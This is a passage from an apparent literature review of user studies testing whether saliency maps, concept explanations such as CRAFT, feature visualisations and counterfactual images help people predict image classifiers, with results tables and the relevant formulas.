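| It labelled another object in the picture | 20 | 71 | 74 |
| The two classes look similar | 112 | 84 | 66 |
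| It relied on the background or setting | 18 | 59 | 41 |
| The ImageNet label was wrong | 6 | 77 | 67 |

Only the drops for similar classes and for backgrounds were statistically significant, and both had also appeared in the first experiment. The drop for similar classes fits the conjecture that maps show where the evidence is but not what it is. The drop for backgrounds doesn't, because when a classifier answers "shower curtain" because it has recognised a bathroom, the location of the evidence is what a person needs to know.

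A simpler explanation may account for both. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time, and people without maps did far better, probably because the wrong label usually resembled something in the picture and the random labels didn't. Five maps, some with most of the picture blacked out, could have distracted people from looking for the resemblance. Shen and Huang acknowledge that the maps may have interfered with one another. Their workers also had no training phase in which to learn how the classifier tends to behave. The experiment is good evidence that a page of heatmaps can make a single mistake harder to understand, but weaker evidence about whether people can learn a classifier's rule from maps over time.

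In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) found that people could guess a classifier's answer from Grad-CAM maps better than chance, and did so best on classes that look alike. They ran HIVE, a set of standard tests of visual explanations, on 950 Mechanical Turk workers in 19 studies of 50 people each. In one test, participants saw four maps of the same photograph, each explaining a different candidate class, with the class names hidden. They had to pick the map for the class the classifier had chosen, so chance was 25 per cent.

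On ImageNet, participants were right 48 per cent of the time when the classifier was correct and 36 per cent when it was wrong. On photographs of 200 bird species, the figures were 69 and 54 per cent. Participants did better on the birds even though the classes share their parts, which suggests that maps can be useful in such cases.

But participants could see the maps while they answered. The map for the winning class may look more focused than the other three, and someone could pick it without knowing which features of a bird the classifier uses. Colin and colleagues took the maps away during the test to rule out this kind of shortcut. The bird result shows that Grad-CAM maps contain some information about the classifier's choice, but not that people understood the choice.

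*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) followed the HIVE procedure on the same bird photographs with current models, mainly vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and mix information between all the patches at every layer. In a pilot with 33 participants, people predicted the model's decision 38.4 per cent of the time with Grad-CAM and 51.5 per cent of the time with a new classifier that scores the parts of the bird separately, adds up the scores and shows them as its explanation.

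The published percentages are all consistent with 99 answers per method, or three per person. The 13-point gap would then be 13 answers, and if the answers were independent, its 95 per cent confidence interval would run from just below zero to about 27 points. Of two older part-based classifiers, one scored above Grad-CAM, at 46.5 per cent, and the other below it, at 33.3 per cent. Each part-based explanation also belongs to its own classifier, so participants who saw different explanations were predicting different models. The new classifier may have been easier to predict regardless of the explanation.

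The clearest test of showing people where a feature is, but not what it is, used line graphs instead of photographs. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used an invented classifier with a known rule. Every graph contained a short peak or a short valley at a random place, among random wiggles of about the same size, and the classifier answered A for a peak and B for a valley. A heatmap marked the feature's location but did not show whether it was a peak or a valley. Each of the 200 participants had 20 practice trials with feedback and then 20 test trials without it, with the heatmap on the screen throughout.

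| Share of the highlighting on the real feature | Accuracy (chance 50%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Some participants who saw a fully correct heatmap worked out what mattered at the highlighted place. A map that shows only where to look can therefore be enough, at least if the rule is simple and never changes. But many participants with a perfect map stayed near chance, and only 14 of the 51 people in that group could name the rule afterwards. The benefit also disappeared quickly as the maps became less accurate. Once 30 per cent of the highlighting missed the feature, nobody scored above 75 per cent.

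This gives another possible reason for the fox result. If people need nearly perfect maps, then maps with ordinary faithfulness scores could be too inaccurate to learn from. That limit would be incidental, because a more accurate attribution method would remove it. However, Baer and colleagues had no group that saw the graphs without a heatmap, and their participants had no real model to understand, so the result can't be applied directly to photographs.

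### Judging whether the answer is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay users whether a classifier's label for a photograph was correct. Everyone saw the photograph, the label, the classifier's confidence, a short definition of the label and three random examples of the class. One group saw nothing more. Two groups also saw attribution maps, and another saw a heatmap from a program that marks the most eye-catching object without using the classifier. The last group also saw the photograph's nearest neighbours, the three training images of the predicted class most similar to it in the network's internal activity.

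| Additional help | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM made practically no difference. The 95 per cent interval around that result is about 4 points either way, based on about 32 people per group and the published spread of scores. Grad-CAM was also no better than the heatmap that ignored the classifier, much as the real maps did no better than the control map on the foxes.

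The nearest training images helped people significantly more than Grad-CAM. In one example, the classifier labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", and the three lorikeets shown beside it had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. Such images show what a class looks like, which a heatmap can't. But they let a person check the label without learning why the classifier chose it, so the result is weak evidence that they explain the classifier better than Grad-CAM does.

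Stanford Dogs contains pictures of 120 breeds, many of them hard for lay people to tell apart. None of the visual aids raised accuracy there, and Extremal Perturbation and the nearest neighbours lowered it significantly. The choice of pictures affects how much can be concluded from this. A third had correct labels, a third were ordinary mistakes, and a third were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered very slightly to fool the classifier. Someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67 per cent of the time, more often than any group in the dog experiment. Nguyen and colleagues found that people with explanations tended to accept more labels, which lowers accuracy when most labels are wrong.

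Leaving out the adversarial images and weighting the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice changed the ranking. People shown nearest neighbours then judged 82.9 per cent of the dog labels correctly, the best result of any group. The classifier alone, with a fixed confidence threshold for accepting a label, got 81.1 per cent right.

With the same weighting, heatmaps did help on ordinary ImageNet pictures. People who saw only the confidence were about 4 points more accurate than the classifier alone, while people with heatmaps were about 6 to 8 points more accurate. This is an exception to the pattern of failure, but the heatmap of the eye-catching object was among those that helped, so pointing people to the main object may be useful whether or not the classifier relied on it.

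A small follow-up with 11 machine learning researchers gave similar results. Five used Grad-CAM and averaged 68.0 per cent, and six used nearest neighbours and averaged 76.7 per cent. The sample is too small to establish the difference, but the results give no evidence that knowing how heatmaps work makes them much more useful. Because the participants were experts on networks rather than dogs, it remains open whether a dog breeder could work out what the network responded to in the areas a heatmap highlights.

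HIVE suggests a similar problem of users trusting predictions too much. Kim and colleagues showed participants one prediction at a time with its Grad-CAM map and asked how confident they were that the prediction was correct. On the bird images, participants believed 72 per cent of the correct predictions and 67 per cent of the wrong ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 71 and 55 per cent.

In a harder version, participants picked the correct class from four maps. They succeeded 71 per cent of the time when the classifier had identified the bird correctly, but only 26 per cent of the time when it had not, which is about chance. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The study had no group without maps, because the class names were hidden and such a group would have had no basis for choosing. Some of the misplaced belief may therefore come from a general habit of trusting computers,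 and the maps may have added little to it.

A comparison with chance can also make an explanation look better than it is. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) showed this in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*. They gave 796 participants bar charts of feature importance for two models that predict Airbnb listing prices, and asked them to pick the more accurate model. As a placebo, one group's charts showed random numbers.

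| Source of the importances | Numeric features only | With sparse categories added | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5% | 60.2% | 54.8% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% | 50.9% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% | 61.6% |

Ridge and lasso are linear models, and their own weights served as the explanation. With the sparse data, people who saw random numbers chose correctly 60 per cent of the time. Dinu and colleagues suspect that these people picked whichever model showed the lower error, which was the right choice in six of the ten examples. SHAP appears to have helped by almost 20 points on that data when compared with chance, but by about 9 when compared with the random-number placebo, which is still a clear positive result. People who saw the ridge model's true weights did worse on the same data than those who saw random numbers.

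The participants judged whole models, and the data were Airbnb listings rather than photographs, so the sizes of these effects don't carry over to images. But the lesson about control groups does carry over, including to HIVE and the bird pilot, neither of which had a placebo.

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) had 166 participants estimate how often a classifier would be right about a class of pictures and predict which pictures it would get right. Participants who saw Grad-CAM maps did better than those who saw maps from LIME or from Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method whose maps mostly trace edges. Every participant saw maps of some kind, so the difference could mean that Grad-CAM helped or that the other two methods did harm.

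### Finding the cue that the classifier relies on

Maps have succeeded most clearly at exposing a biased classifier, as on Husky vs. Wolf, but that task still measured success by asking people to predict the classifier's answers. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) measured separately whether people could notice the image features a network was sensitive to and whether they could predict its output for new images. It used maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the score back through the network and divides it among the pixels. The maps helped participants notice some of the features but gave them very limited help in predicting the output.

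This is the best evidence that success at one task doesn't imply success at the other, because both used the same maps and the same network. Knowing that a network responds to a certain feature isn't enough to predict its answer if other features also count and nobody knows how the network weighs them. A husky classifier that relies almost entirely on the background is easier to predict because other features hardly count.

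Maps don't always reveal the cue either. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) reports an experiment in which 50 Mechanical Turk workers saw four images with their maps and judged which of two concepts mattered more to the model. The workers were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They were also about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. The experiment compared two attribution methods, and whenever one conveyed the more important concept, the other conveyed the wrong one.

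At least part of that failure is incidental rather than fundamental, because the outcome depended on the attribution method. But a user can't tell from the map which method to trust.

People may also infer more from an explanation than it supports. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested 200 people on four kinds of explanation of simple, transparent models. Feature importance was among the easiest to understand but also among the most likely to lead people to unsupported conclusions, and those who drew such conclusions tended to be overconfident. If the same happens with photographs, someone who sees a fox's ear highlighted may decide that its pointed shape mattered without realizing that this is a guess.

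### Ratings and preferences

Several recent experiments with heatmaps measured none of these abilities. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether a map gave them enough information and whether they trusted the classification. In *ShapBPT* (2026), participants ranked four maps from most to least helpful. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), participants named the object in a partly masked image and then chose the clearest heatmap. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people said which class a heatmap showed the model focusing on. This last task comes closest to testing understanding, but it checks whether people can read a heatmap, which they can do without being able to predict what the model will do.

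Ratings are a poor substitute for such a test. Kares and colleagues found no difference in trust or satisfaction among the three kinds of map, although one was more useful. In the line-graph experiment, people's ratings tracked their accuracy only when the heatmap was fully correct, so the ratings were least informative when the heatmap was flawed and users needed a warning. Participants in HIVE rated their own understanding lower after learning their scores.

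None of these experiments repeated the fox task, with new models or with old ones.

### Where the results agree

Automatic scores are poor guides to whether a map will help people, and the studies agree on this more than on anything else. Nguyen and colleagues found correlations of 0.15 to 0.22 between three such scores and people's accuracy for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and correlations close to zero in every other case. Kim and colleagues also found no meaningful relationship. However, both teams used scores that measure how well a map covers the labelled object, and a faithful map would score badly if the classifier relied on snow rather than the object. Kares and colleagues included measures of faithfulness, and found that Guided Backpropagation had the best automatic scores but Grad-CAM helped people most.

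*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of attribution maps for images. The maps sometimes improved people's performance, but often made no difference or even reduced it. They helped more often when the task was about the AI, such as predicting its answers or finding its biases, than when people had to classify the image themselves. In tasks about the AI, maps usually helped only when the AI was wrong.

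That last finding makes it harder to explain the fox result by the classifier's errors alone. The classifier got half the fox pictures wrong, and in other studies maps have helped most often when the classifier was wrong. Müller also found that the choice of attribution method had surprisingly little effect. This is some evidence against the hope that a better heatmap would solve the problem, although it covers only methods that researchers have already tried.

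Similarity between classes is a more promising explanation, but it can't be enough on its own to make maps useless. Maps failed to help people with the foxes and the dog breeds, and they did harm when an ImageNet classifier had confused two similar classes. However, maps did help people predict the leaf classifier's answers, and people guessed a bird classifier's answers from Grad-CAM maps well above chance. The leaf and bird classifiers were trained for those particular classes, whereas the fox and dog experiments used networks trained on all of ImageNet, so the networks may differ in how consistently they use their evidence.

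## Experiments that change the explanation: concepts instead of maps

If attribution maps failed on the foxes because they don't show what mattered at the highlighted places, an explanation that does should help. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) developed a concept-based method for this purpose in *CRAFT* and tried it on the same three tasks. All four researchers from the original experiment took part.

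The CRAFT paper opens with a photograph of an astronaut on the moon that an ImageNet network labelled "shovel". A heatmap of the picture doesn't explain the mistake. CRAFT traces it to dirt and the ski pants people often wear to clear snow, two visual patterns that the network associates with shovels.

### How CRAFT extracts concepts

CRAFT starts with a class, such as "chain saw", and collects pictures that the network labels that way, whether or not the label is right. It takes random crops from these pictures and resizes each one to the network's input size.

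Suppose the network consists of an earlier part $g$ and a later part $h$, so that $f(x) = h(g(x))$. CRAFT feeds $n$ crops into $g$ and records the activations, which are the $p$ numbers that $g$ produces for each crop after averaging over positions. They form a table $A$ with one row per crop. Because the layer ends in a ReLU, no entry is negative. CRAFT then approximates $A$ by the product of two much smaller tables:

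$$(U, W) = \arg\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \; \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert A - U W^{\top} \rVert_F^2$$

The expression to minimise is half the sum of the squared errors over all entries. Each of the $r$ columns of $W$ is a concept, meaning a particular mixture of activations. Fel and colleagues used 25 concepts. Each row of $U$ gives the amount of every concept in a crop, so a crop's activations might be 0.8 of one concept plus 0.3 of another. Since no entry of $U$ or $W$ can be negative, concepts cannot cancel each other out, which encourages each one to capture a separate part of the scene.

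CRAFT shows a person each concept as a set of image crops in which that concept is strongly present. For "chain saw", the crops seemed to show the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. People chose these names after looking at the crops, since CRAFT produces no words. If a concept seems to mix several things, CRAFT can take the 10 per cent of crops in which it is strongest and factor their activations again at an earlier layer, which splits the concept into sub-concepts.

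A pattern can recur in the activations without affecting the network's answer, so CRAFT also has to rank the concepts. It multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and runs them through the rest of the network to get an output $Y$. The importance of concept $i$ is its total Sobol index:

$$S_i^T = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\, \mathbb{V}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i}) \,\big]}{\mathbb{V}(Y)}, \qquad Y = h\big((U \odot M)\, W^{\top}\big)$$

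The numerator is a measure of how much the output varies as $M_i$ changes with all the other multipliers, $M_{\sim i}$, fixed, averaged over the possible values of the others. A concept that has no effect on the output gets an index of 0. If the output is simply $M_1 M_2$, so that neither concept has an effect without the other, each gets an index of 4/7. The two add up to more than 1 because each index includes the interaction between them.

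The last step locates the concepts in a new image. CRAFT keeps $W$ fixed, computes how much of each concept the image contains, and applies an attribution method such as Grad-CAM to that amount instead of to the class score. This requires the derivative of the factorisation, which Fel and colleagues obtain from how the best solution shifts when the activations change slightly. This gives a separate heatmap for each concept, so a person sees where the concept appears in the image as well as examples of it.

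People can usually recognise that such a set of crops belongs together. Fel and colleagues showed 73 volunteers five crops from one class, four of which shared a concept, and asked them to find the odd one out. Volunteers without a background in machine learning chose correctly 61 per cent of the time and those who worked in the field 70 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

### Results on the same three tasks

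Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT with the concept heatmaps and with the example crops alone. They also tested ACE, an older method by Ghorbani and colleagues that cuts each picture into segments, fills the area around each segment with a reference value, and groups segments with similar activations. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three sessions, with the Utility score in brackets.

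| Explanation | Husky vs. Wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 (1.00) | 75.2 (1.00) | 59.9 (1.00) |
| Best attribution method for the task | 82.5 (1.34) | 85.0 (1.13) | 60.0 (1.00) |
| ACE | 71.0 (1.15) | 78.6 (1.05) | 47.0 (0.78) |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8 (1.38) | 84.6 (1.12) | 52.8 (0.88) |
| CRAFT | 94.5 (1.53) | 86.1 (1.15) | 52.2 (0.87) |

CRAFT has the highest score on the huskies and the leaves. On the foxes, people with any of the three concept explanations did worse than people with no explanation, and about as well as chance. More examples didn't help. The CRAFT group's accuracy on the foxes fell from 56.5 per cent in the first session to 49.4 per cent in the last.

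These comparisons have a weakness, because Fel and colleagues evidently reused the results from the original experiment and recruited new people only for the concept explanations. The accuracies for the no-explanation group, the control group and the six attribution methods agree to the first decimal place in the two papers, in every session of every task. New participants would practically never reproduce all 72 numbers. Fel and colleagues also list participants only for the concept groups, which for the foxes were 22 people with CRAFT, 26 with concepts only and 31 with ACE.

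Reusing results saves money, but it means that participants were not randomly assigned to get concepts rather than maps or no explanation. The later participants may have differed from the earlier ones in ways unrelated to the explanations. This hardly matters for the huskies, where CRAFT's advantage over no explanation is 33 points, but for the foxes it makes it hard to say whether the concepts did harm.

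CRAFT's explanations are much less likely to have helped. If individual scores varied as much as in the original fox groups, with a standard deviation of about 11 points, the 95 per cent interval for CRAFT's effect runs from a loss of about 14 points to a loss of about 2. CRAFT could have given a benefit of 10 points, like Saliency's on the leaves, only if the new participants had started out about 18 points worse at the task.

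The sizes of the gains also fit poorly with the conjecture that people need to know what mattered as well as where. Knowing what mattered should help least with the huskies, since anyone can see that a highlighted background is snow. Yet CRAFT beat the best attribution method by 12 points on the huskies and by only about 1 point on the leaves, where the classes share their parts. Chance alone could shift the leaf difference by about 4 points in either direction.

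CRAFT may instead have done so well on the huskies because its example crops summarise a whole class rather than a single decision. People who see crops of snow among the main concepts for one label have practically been told the rule. After five pictures, the CRAFT group already predicted the classifier correctly 91 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for Grad-CAM. Because CRAFT both replaced maps with concepts and summarised whole classes, even a success on the foxes would not have shown which change helped.

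### Three readings of the fox result

The CRAFT result counts against the simplest version of the conjecture that people failed with maps because the "what" information was missing. In that version, showing people the concepts as well as their locations would be enough. The result doesn't rule out a weaker version, in which people need this information and something else too, such as a classifier that uses its evidence consistently.

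But CRAFT may not have supplied the kind of information Colin and colleagues had in mind in their conjecture, such as whether an ear is pointed or round. People can see from a set of ear crops that ears matter, but they still have to work out whether the network responds to the shape, the colour or the fur. CRAFT's concepts for the dog breed "English springer" appeared to be eyes, nose and fluffy ears, which would describe many other spaniels equally well. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts are hard to define and that people may see in them what they expect to see, and they suggest adding captions.

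The ranking could also favour the wrong concepts. Suppose the score for "kit fox" is $u_1 + u_2$ and the score for "red fox" is $u_1 - u_2$, where $u_1$ is the amount of fox fur in the picture and $u_2$ is the amount of some feature of the ears. If the picture contains equal amounts of both, the two concepts have the same Sobol index for either score. But the difference between the scores is $2u_2$, so the fur has no effect on which of the two labels scores higher. Ranking concepts by their effect on that difference might help people more when two classes look alike, and would be a fairly small change to the method.

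The remaining possibility is that no explanation would have worked, because the network has no rule for these foxes that people could learn from 15 pictures. The mislabelled "kit fox" photographs make this plausible, as does the failure so far of six attribution methods and three concept explanations to raise accuracy. However, the second paper doesn't independently confirm that the maps fail, because its reused groups are the same people tested on the same pictures.

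The data fit all three readings. A group given an explanation known to be correct and complete would separate them, but the CRAFT experiment had no such group. An experiment by Sixt and colleagues, described by Colin and colleagues, comes somewhat closer. Sixt and colleagues generated artificial images, so they knew which attributes biased the classifier, and asked people to identify those attributes. Neither concept-based nor counterfactual explanations made people more accurate than no explanation. Explanations can therefore fail to convey a classifier's bias even when the bias is definite and known to the researchers, so it would be hasty to attribute the whole fox result to a messy classifier.

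### Later tests of extracted concepts

The later experiments described below provide evidence on whether the concepts make sense to people, but none of them had people predict how a classifier chooses between two ImageNet classes that look alike.

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) compared CRAFT's concepts with single neurons. It used 16,835 answers from 481 people about two ImageNet networks, one of them a ResNet-50. In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or concept and nine contrasting images. They then picked which of two new images shared the pattern of the first nine.

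People did better with concepts than with neurons, especially in the deeper layers. The usual explanation is that a network represents more patterns than it has neurons, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated patterns, while a concept can combine many neurons to isolate one pattern. The experiment makes it less likely that CRAFT failed on the foxes because people generally can't recognise its concepts. But recognising a tram in nine pictures is much easier than noticing a difference between two kinds of fox ear, and the participants never had to predict a label.

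Much of the recent work uses sparse autoencoders, which pursue the same aim on a larger scale. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network trained to rewrite the activations $e$ of the network under study as a longer list $z$, most of whose entries are usually zero, and to recover $e$ from that list:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{enc}(e - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{e} = W_{dec}\, z + b_{pre}$$

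Here $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU, and training adjusts the tables $W$ and the offsets $b$. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, which ideally stands for one thing a person could name. CRAFT used 25 concepts for a class. A sparse autoencoder usually has more features than the layer has numbers, so it might find finer distinctions than CRAFT did, perhaps including the shape of an ear.

Researchers have rarely checked this with people. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that most work on vision models judges the features by indirect measures, such as how accurately they reproduce the activations. In their survey, 16 people described two features in words and then estimated how strongly each would respond to parts of new images. Most correctly identified the features as "branches" and "water". Participants found estimating the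 responses harder. Their estimates had an average correlation with the true responses of 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water.

A language model that read captions of the image parts did better on both features, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.88. Chiaburu and colleagues then used language models to score features from 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and picture set, including a set with 100 ImageNet classes. The average correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, and the descriptions mostly used generic words. The low scores may partly reflect detail lost in the captions. But "ear" or "fur" alone would not explain why a network classified an image as "kit fox" rather than "red fox".

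The usual measures of quality also gave conflicting results. Autoencoders that reproduced the activations almost perfectly could have features that were hard to describe, so a good technical score is weak evidence that people would understand the features. Researchers found the same problem with attribution maps.

Even a feature with an obvious meaning may not affect the classifier's answer. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes this point about features whose most strongly activating images look alike. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls for explanations that researchers can check by changing a feature and observing what the model does. Such a check could establish that an ear feature influences the choice between the foxes, but not whether people could use that feature to predict the choice.

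*ConSim* (2025) uses a language model instead of human participants, and scores concept-based explanations by how well the language model can predict a classifier's output after reading them. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), which studies text classifiers, warns that the language model can make these predictions without relying on the explanations.

### Showing people generated images

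Extracted concepts still rely on existing photographs, in which shape, colour and texture occur together. A generated image can in principle isolate the property that matters. Feature visualisation generates images by searching for one that activates a chosen part of the network as strongly as possible. For the "white shark" output, the image should contain whatever features the network uses to recognise a white shark.

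Without restrictions, the search produces noise that excites the network but means nothing to people. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, introduced a remedy called MACO. Any image is a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). People recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO therefore fixes the magnitudes $m$ at their average over natural photographs and searches only over the phases $\varphi$:

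$$\varphi^{\star} = \arg\max_{\varphi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[ \mathcal{L}_v\big( \tau( \mathcal{F}^{-1}( m\, e^{i\varphi} ) ) \big) \Big]$$

$\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image, $\tau$ crops it at random and adds a little noise, and $\mathcal{L}_v$ is the activation to maximise.

The researchers tested MACO with 174 people and three networks. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and had to pick the copy that would activate one of a network's outputs more. Some participants also saw visualisations for that output. Those who saw MACO images did significantly better than those who saw images from an older method by Olah and colleagues. The group with the older images did not differ significantly from people who saw no visualisation.

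This is the most encouraging result for "what" explanations on networks of this kind, since a picture of what the network responds to helped people judge which part of a photograph mattered. However, the visualisations stayed on the screen, and participants only had to compare two versions of the same photograph. Someone could succeed by noticing that one square covers the shark's head. To predict whether the network will answer "kit fox" or "red fox", a person would have to compare two outputs whose ideal images might both look like foxes. The researchers also point out that a network may rely on patterns that don't occur in natural photographs, and MACO's restriction could hide these.

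Counterfactual images address the choice between two classes more directly. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, describe the ideal as a plausible image, close to the original, that the classifier confidently assigns to another class. In symbols, one looks for

$$x^{\star} = \arg\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{such that } \mathrm{class}(x') = c' \text{ and } x' \text{ looks realistic},$$

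where $d$ measures how much the image has changed and $c'$ is the other class. For a fox labelled "kit fox", the result might be the same animal with slightly shorter ears, now labelled "red fox". That would answer the question of whether the ear's length or its colour mattered, at least for this picture, and nobody would have to infer it from a highlighted patch.

Counterfactual images can show only the changes their generator can produce, and if the generator tends to change several things together, people won't know which one affected the classifier's output. *DiG IN Diffusion Guidance* (2024) produced counterfactual images for ImageNet classes, but its user study compared two ways of generating them.

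Experiments on whether counterfactuals help people have had mixed results. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) reviews them and finds signs that other factors, such as how familiar people are with the subject, have a greater effect. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) did find a benefit from better counterfactuals. Participants learned to distinguish look-alike bird species from pictures that were blurred except for highlighted regions, and they learned more when those regions showed the same part of both birds. However, the researchers had chosen pictures that made this advantage especially large.

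Learning to tell two species apart is different from learning how a classifier does it. *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion* (Chiquier, Avrech et al., 2025) generates images that isolate small differences between categories, including ones that experts struggle to put into words. These images could teach a layperson to identify foxes fairly well, but that skill doesn't help on the fox task. A counterfactual for that task would have to show what changes the classifier's output, even if it has nothing to do with what makes an animal a kit fox.

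## Experiments that change the model being explained

CRAFT's concepts helped people no more than attribution maps did on the fox images, so the problem may be the classifier. The first of Fel's two hypotheses is that the network's reasoning is too far from human reasoning for people to follow, even with an accurate map. If so, a better attribution method wouldn't help, and the remedy would be a different network, ideally one with the same accuracy.

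If maps did help people predict a retrained network on the same two fox classes, the limit would come from the combination of map and model rather than from maps in general, because only the network would have changed. Researchers would need to test the retrained network with a separate group who see no explanations, since it might be easier to predict for reasons unrelated to maps. If people predicted the old network correctly 60 per cent of the time and the new one 75 per cent of the time, with or without maps, the new network would be more predictable but its maps still wouldn't help. The retrained network would also make different errors, so researchers would have to choose new fox pictures to keep it wrong on half of them.

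### Training a classifier to match human importance maps

In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) first measured how far networks and people agree about which parts of a picture matter. Most of their maps of what people found important came from ClickMe, a game in which a player marks the parts of an ImageNet photograph that seem important for recognising the object. The marked parts appear on a blank canvas, and a neural network tries to name the object from them. A pixel's importance is the share of players who clicked on it. The game produced maps for 196,499 photographs.

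The researchers made saliency maps for 84 networks and computed the rank correlation between each network's maps and the human maps. They divided the result by the correlation between two halves of the human players, so a network that agreed with people as well as people agree with each other would score 100 per cent. The highest-scoring network reached 38 per cent. Among networks more accurate than that one, scores fell as accuracy rose, and the most accurate network scored 22 per cent. Only half of the networks beat a control that used the average of the human maps, which mostly marks the centre, for every picture.

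Fel's hypothesis predicts low agreement, but speckle in the saliency maps could also cause it. Speckle lowers a saliency map's correlation with a smooth human map, no matter what the network relies on.

To raise the agreement, the researchers added a penalty to the training, a procedure they call harmonization:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{CE}(f, x, y) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big\| \big(z(P_i(\nabla_x f(x)))\big)^+ - \big(z(P_i(\phi))\big)^+ \Big\|_2 + \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

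The first term is the usual penalty for wrong labels, and the last is a standard penalty on large weights $\theta_j$. The middle term compares the network's gradient with the human map $\phi$. $P_i$ turns each map into a series of smaller and blurrier copies, so that a highlight a few pixels off adds little to the penalty. The function $z$ rescales every map to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that only the patterns are compared. The plus sign sets negative values to zero, so that only the important regions count. Because the penalty contains a gradient, training differentiates the network twice. The middle term drops out for photographs without a human map.

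Harmonization raised one vision transformer's agreement with people from 28.7 to 72.6 per cent and improved its ImageNet accuracy by 4 per cent. A ResNet-50, the type of network in the fox task, improved similarly. Another network agreed more with people, but its accuracy hardly improved.

These agreement scores measure what the training optimised, though on different photographs, so they mainly show that the training worked. A timed experiment is better evidence that the networks' decisions changed. The researchers revealed between 1 and 100 per cent of the important pixels in 200 pictures. The networks classified these pictures, and 199 people had 550 milliseconds to decide whether each one contained an animal. As more pixels became visible, the harmonized transformer's accuracy rose much as people's did, although nothing in the training required this.

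But the participants classified animals, and the paper reports no test of whether they could predict a network's output. Fel's thesis presents harmonization as a response to the fox result, yet its chapter on harmonization doesn't repeat the fox task with a harmonized network.

Harmonization might not help there. In images of animals, people mostly clicked on parts of the face, so a network trained to rely on faces would probably have maps that highlight the face for both a kit fox and a red fox. Colin and colleagues expect maps to fail in this situation. The human maps show only which locations matter, so the penalty can't make a network respond to the same visual property of the face as people do. A harmonized network might still become easier to predict if its mistakes became more like people's, but people could then predict it without a map by asking themselves which fox they see.

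Fel also proves a theorem that bears on the missing "what". If two models have identical maps for every possible image, their scores can differ only by a constant. This holds for Saliency, Gradient times Input, Integrated Gradients and Occlusion. For the gradient, if $\nabla f = \nabla \psi$ everywhere, then $f - \psi$ has a gradient of zero, so it is constant. The gradient has to keep its sign, because the functions $x$ and $-x$ have the same map if it shows absolute values.

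A complete collection of signed maps therefore determines how the score responds to everything in an image, including the shape of an ear. If maps lack "what" information, the reason must be that people see too few of them (15 in the fox task) or cannot infer enough from them.

### Limiting how fast the score can change

Harmonization needs a large supply of human maps. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, instead restrict which functions the network can compute. A function is 1-Lipschitz if, for any two images $x$ and $z$,

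$$|f(x) - f(z)| \le \lVert x - z \rVert,$$

so the score can never change by more than the image does. An ordinary network has no such limit. It is a chain of functions, and if each of ten layers can double a difference, together they can multiply it by 1,024. A change too faint to see can then flip the label, which researchers call an adversarial attack. The gradient points in the direction that changes the score fastest, and in an ordinary network that direction is often a pattern of specks. Saliency is right to highlight the specks, but nobody would recognise them as evidence for a fox.

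In a 1-Lipschitz network, moving the score from 1 to −1 requires changing the image by at least 2. To keep two classes that far apart, the network has to rely on large differences between them, so faint specks lose their influence. But the Lipschitz limit alone doesn't make the gradient smooth. The function $\sin(100x)/100$ is 1-Lipschitz, yet its slope goes from 1 to −1 as $x$ moves by about 0.03.

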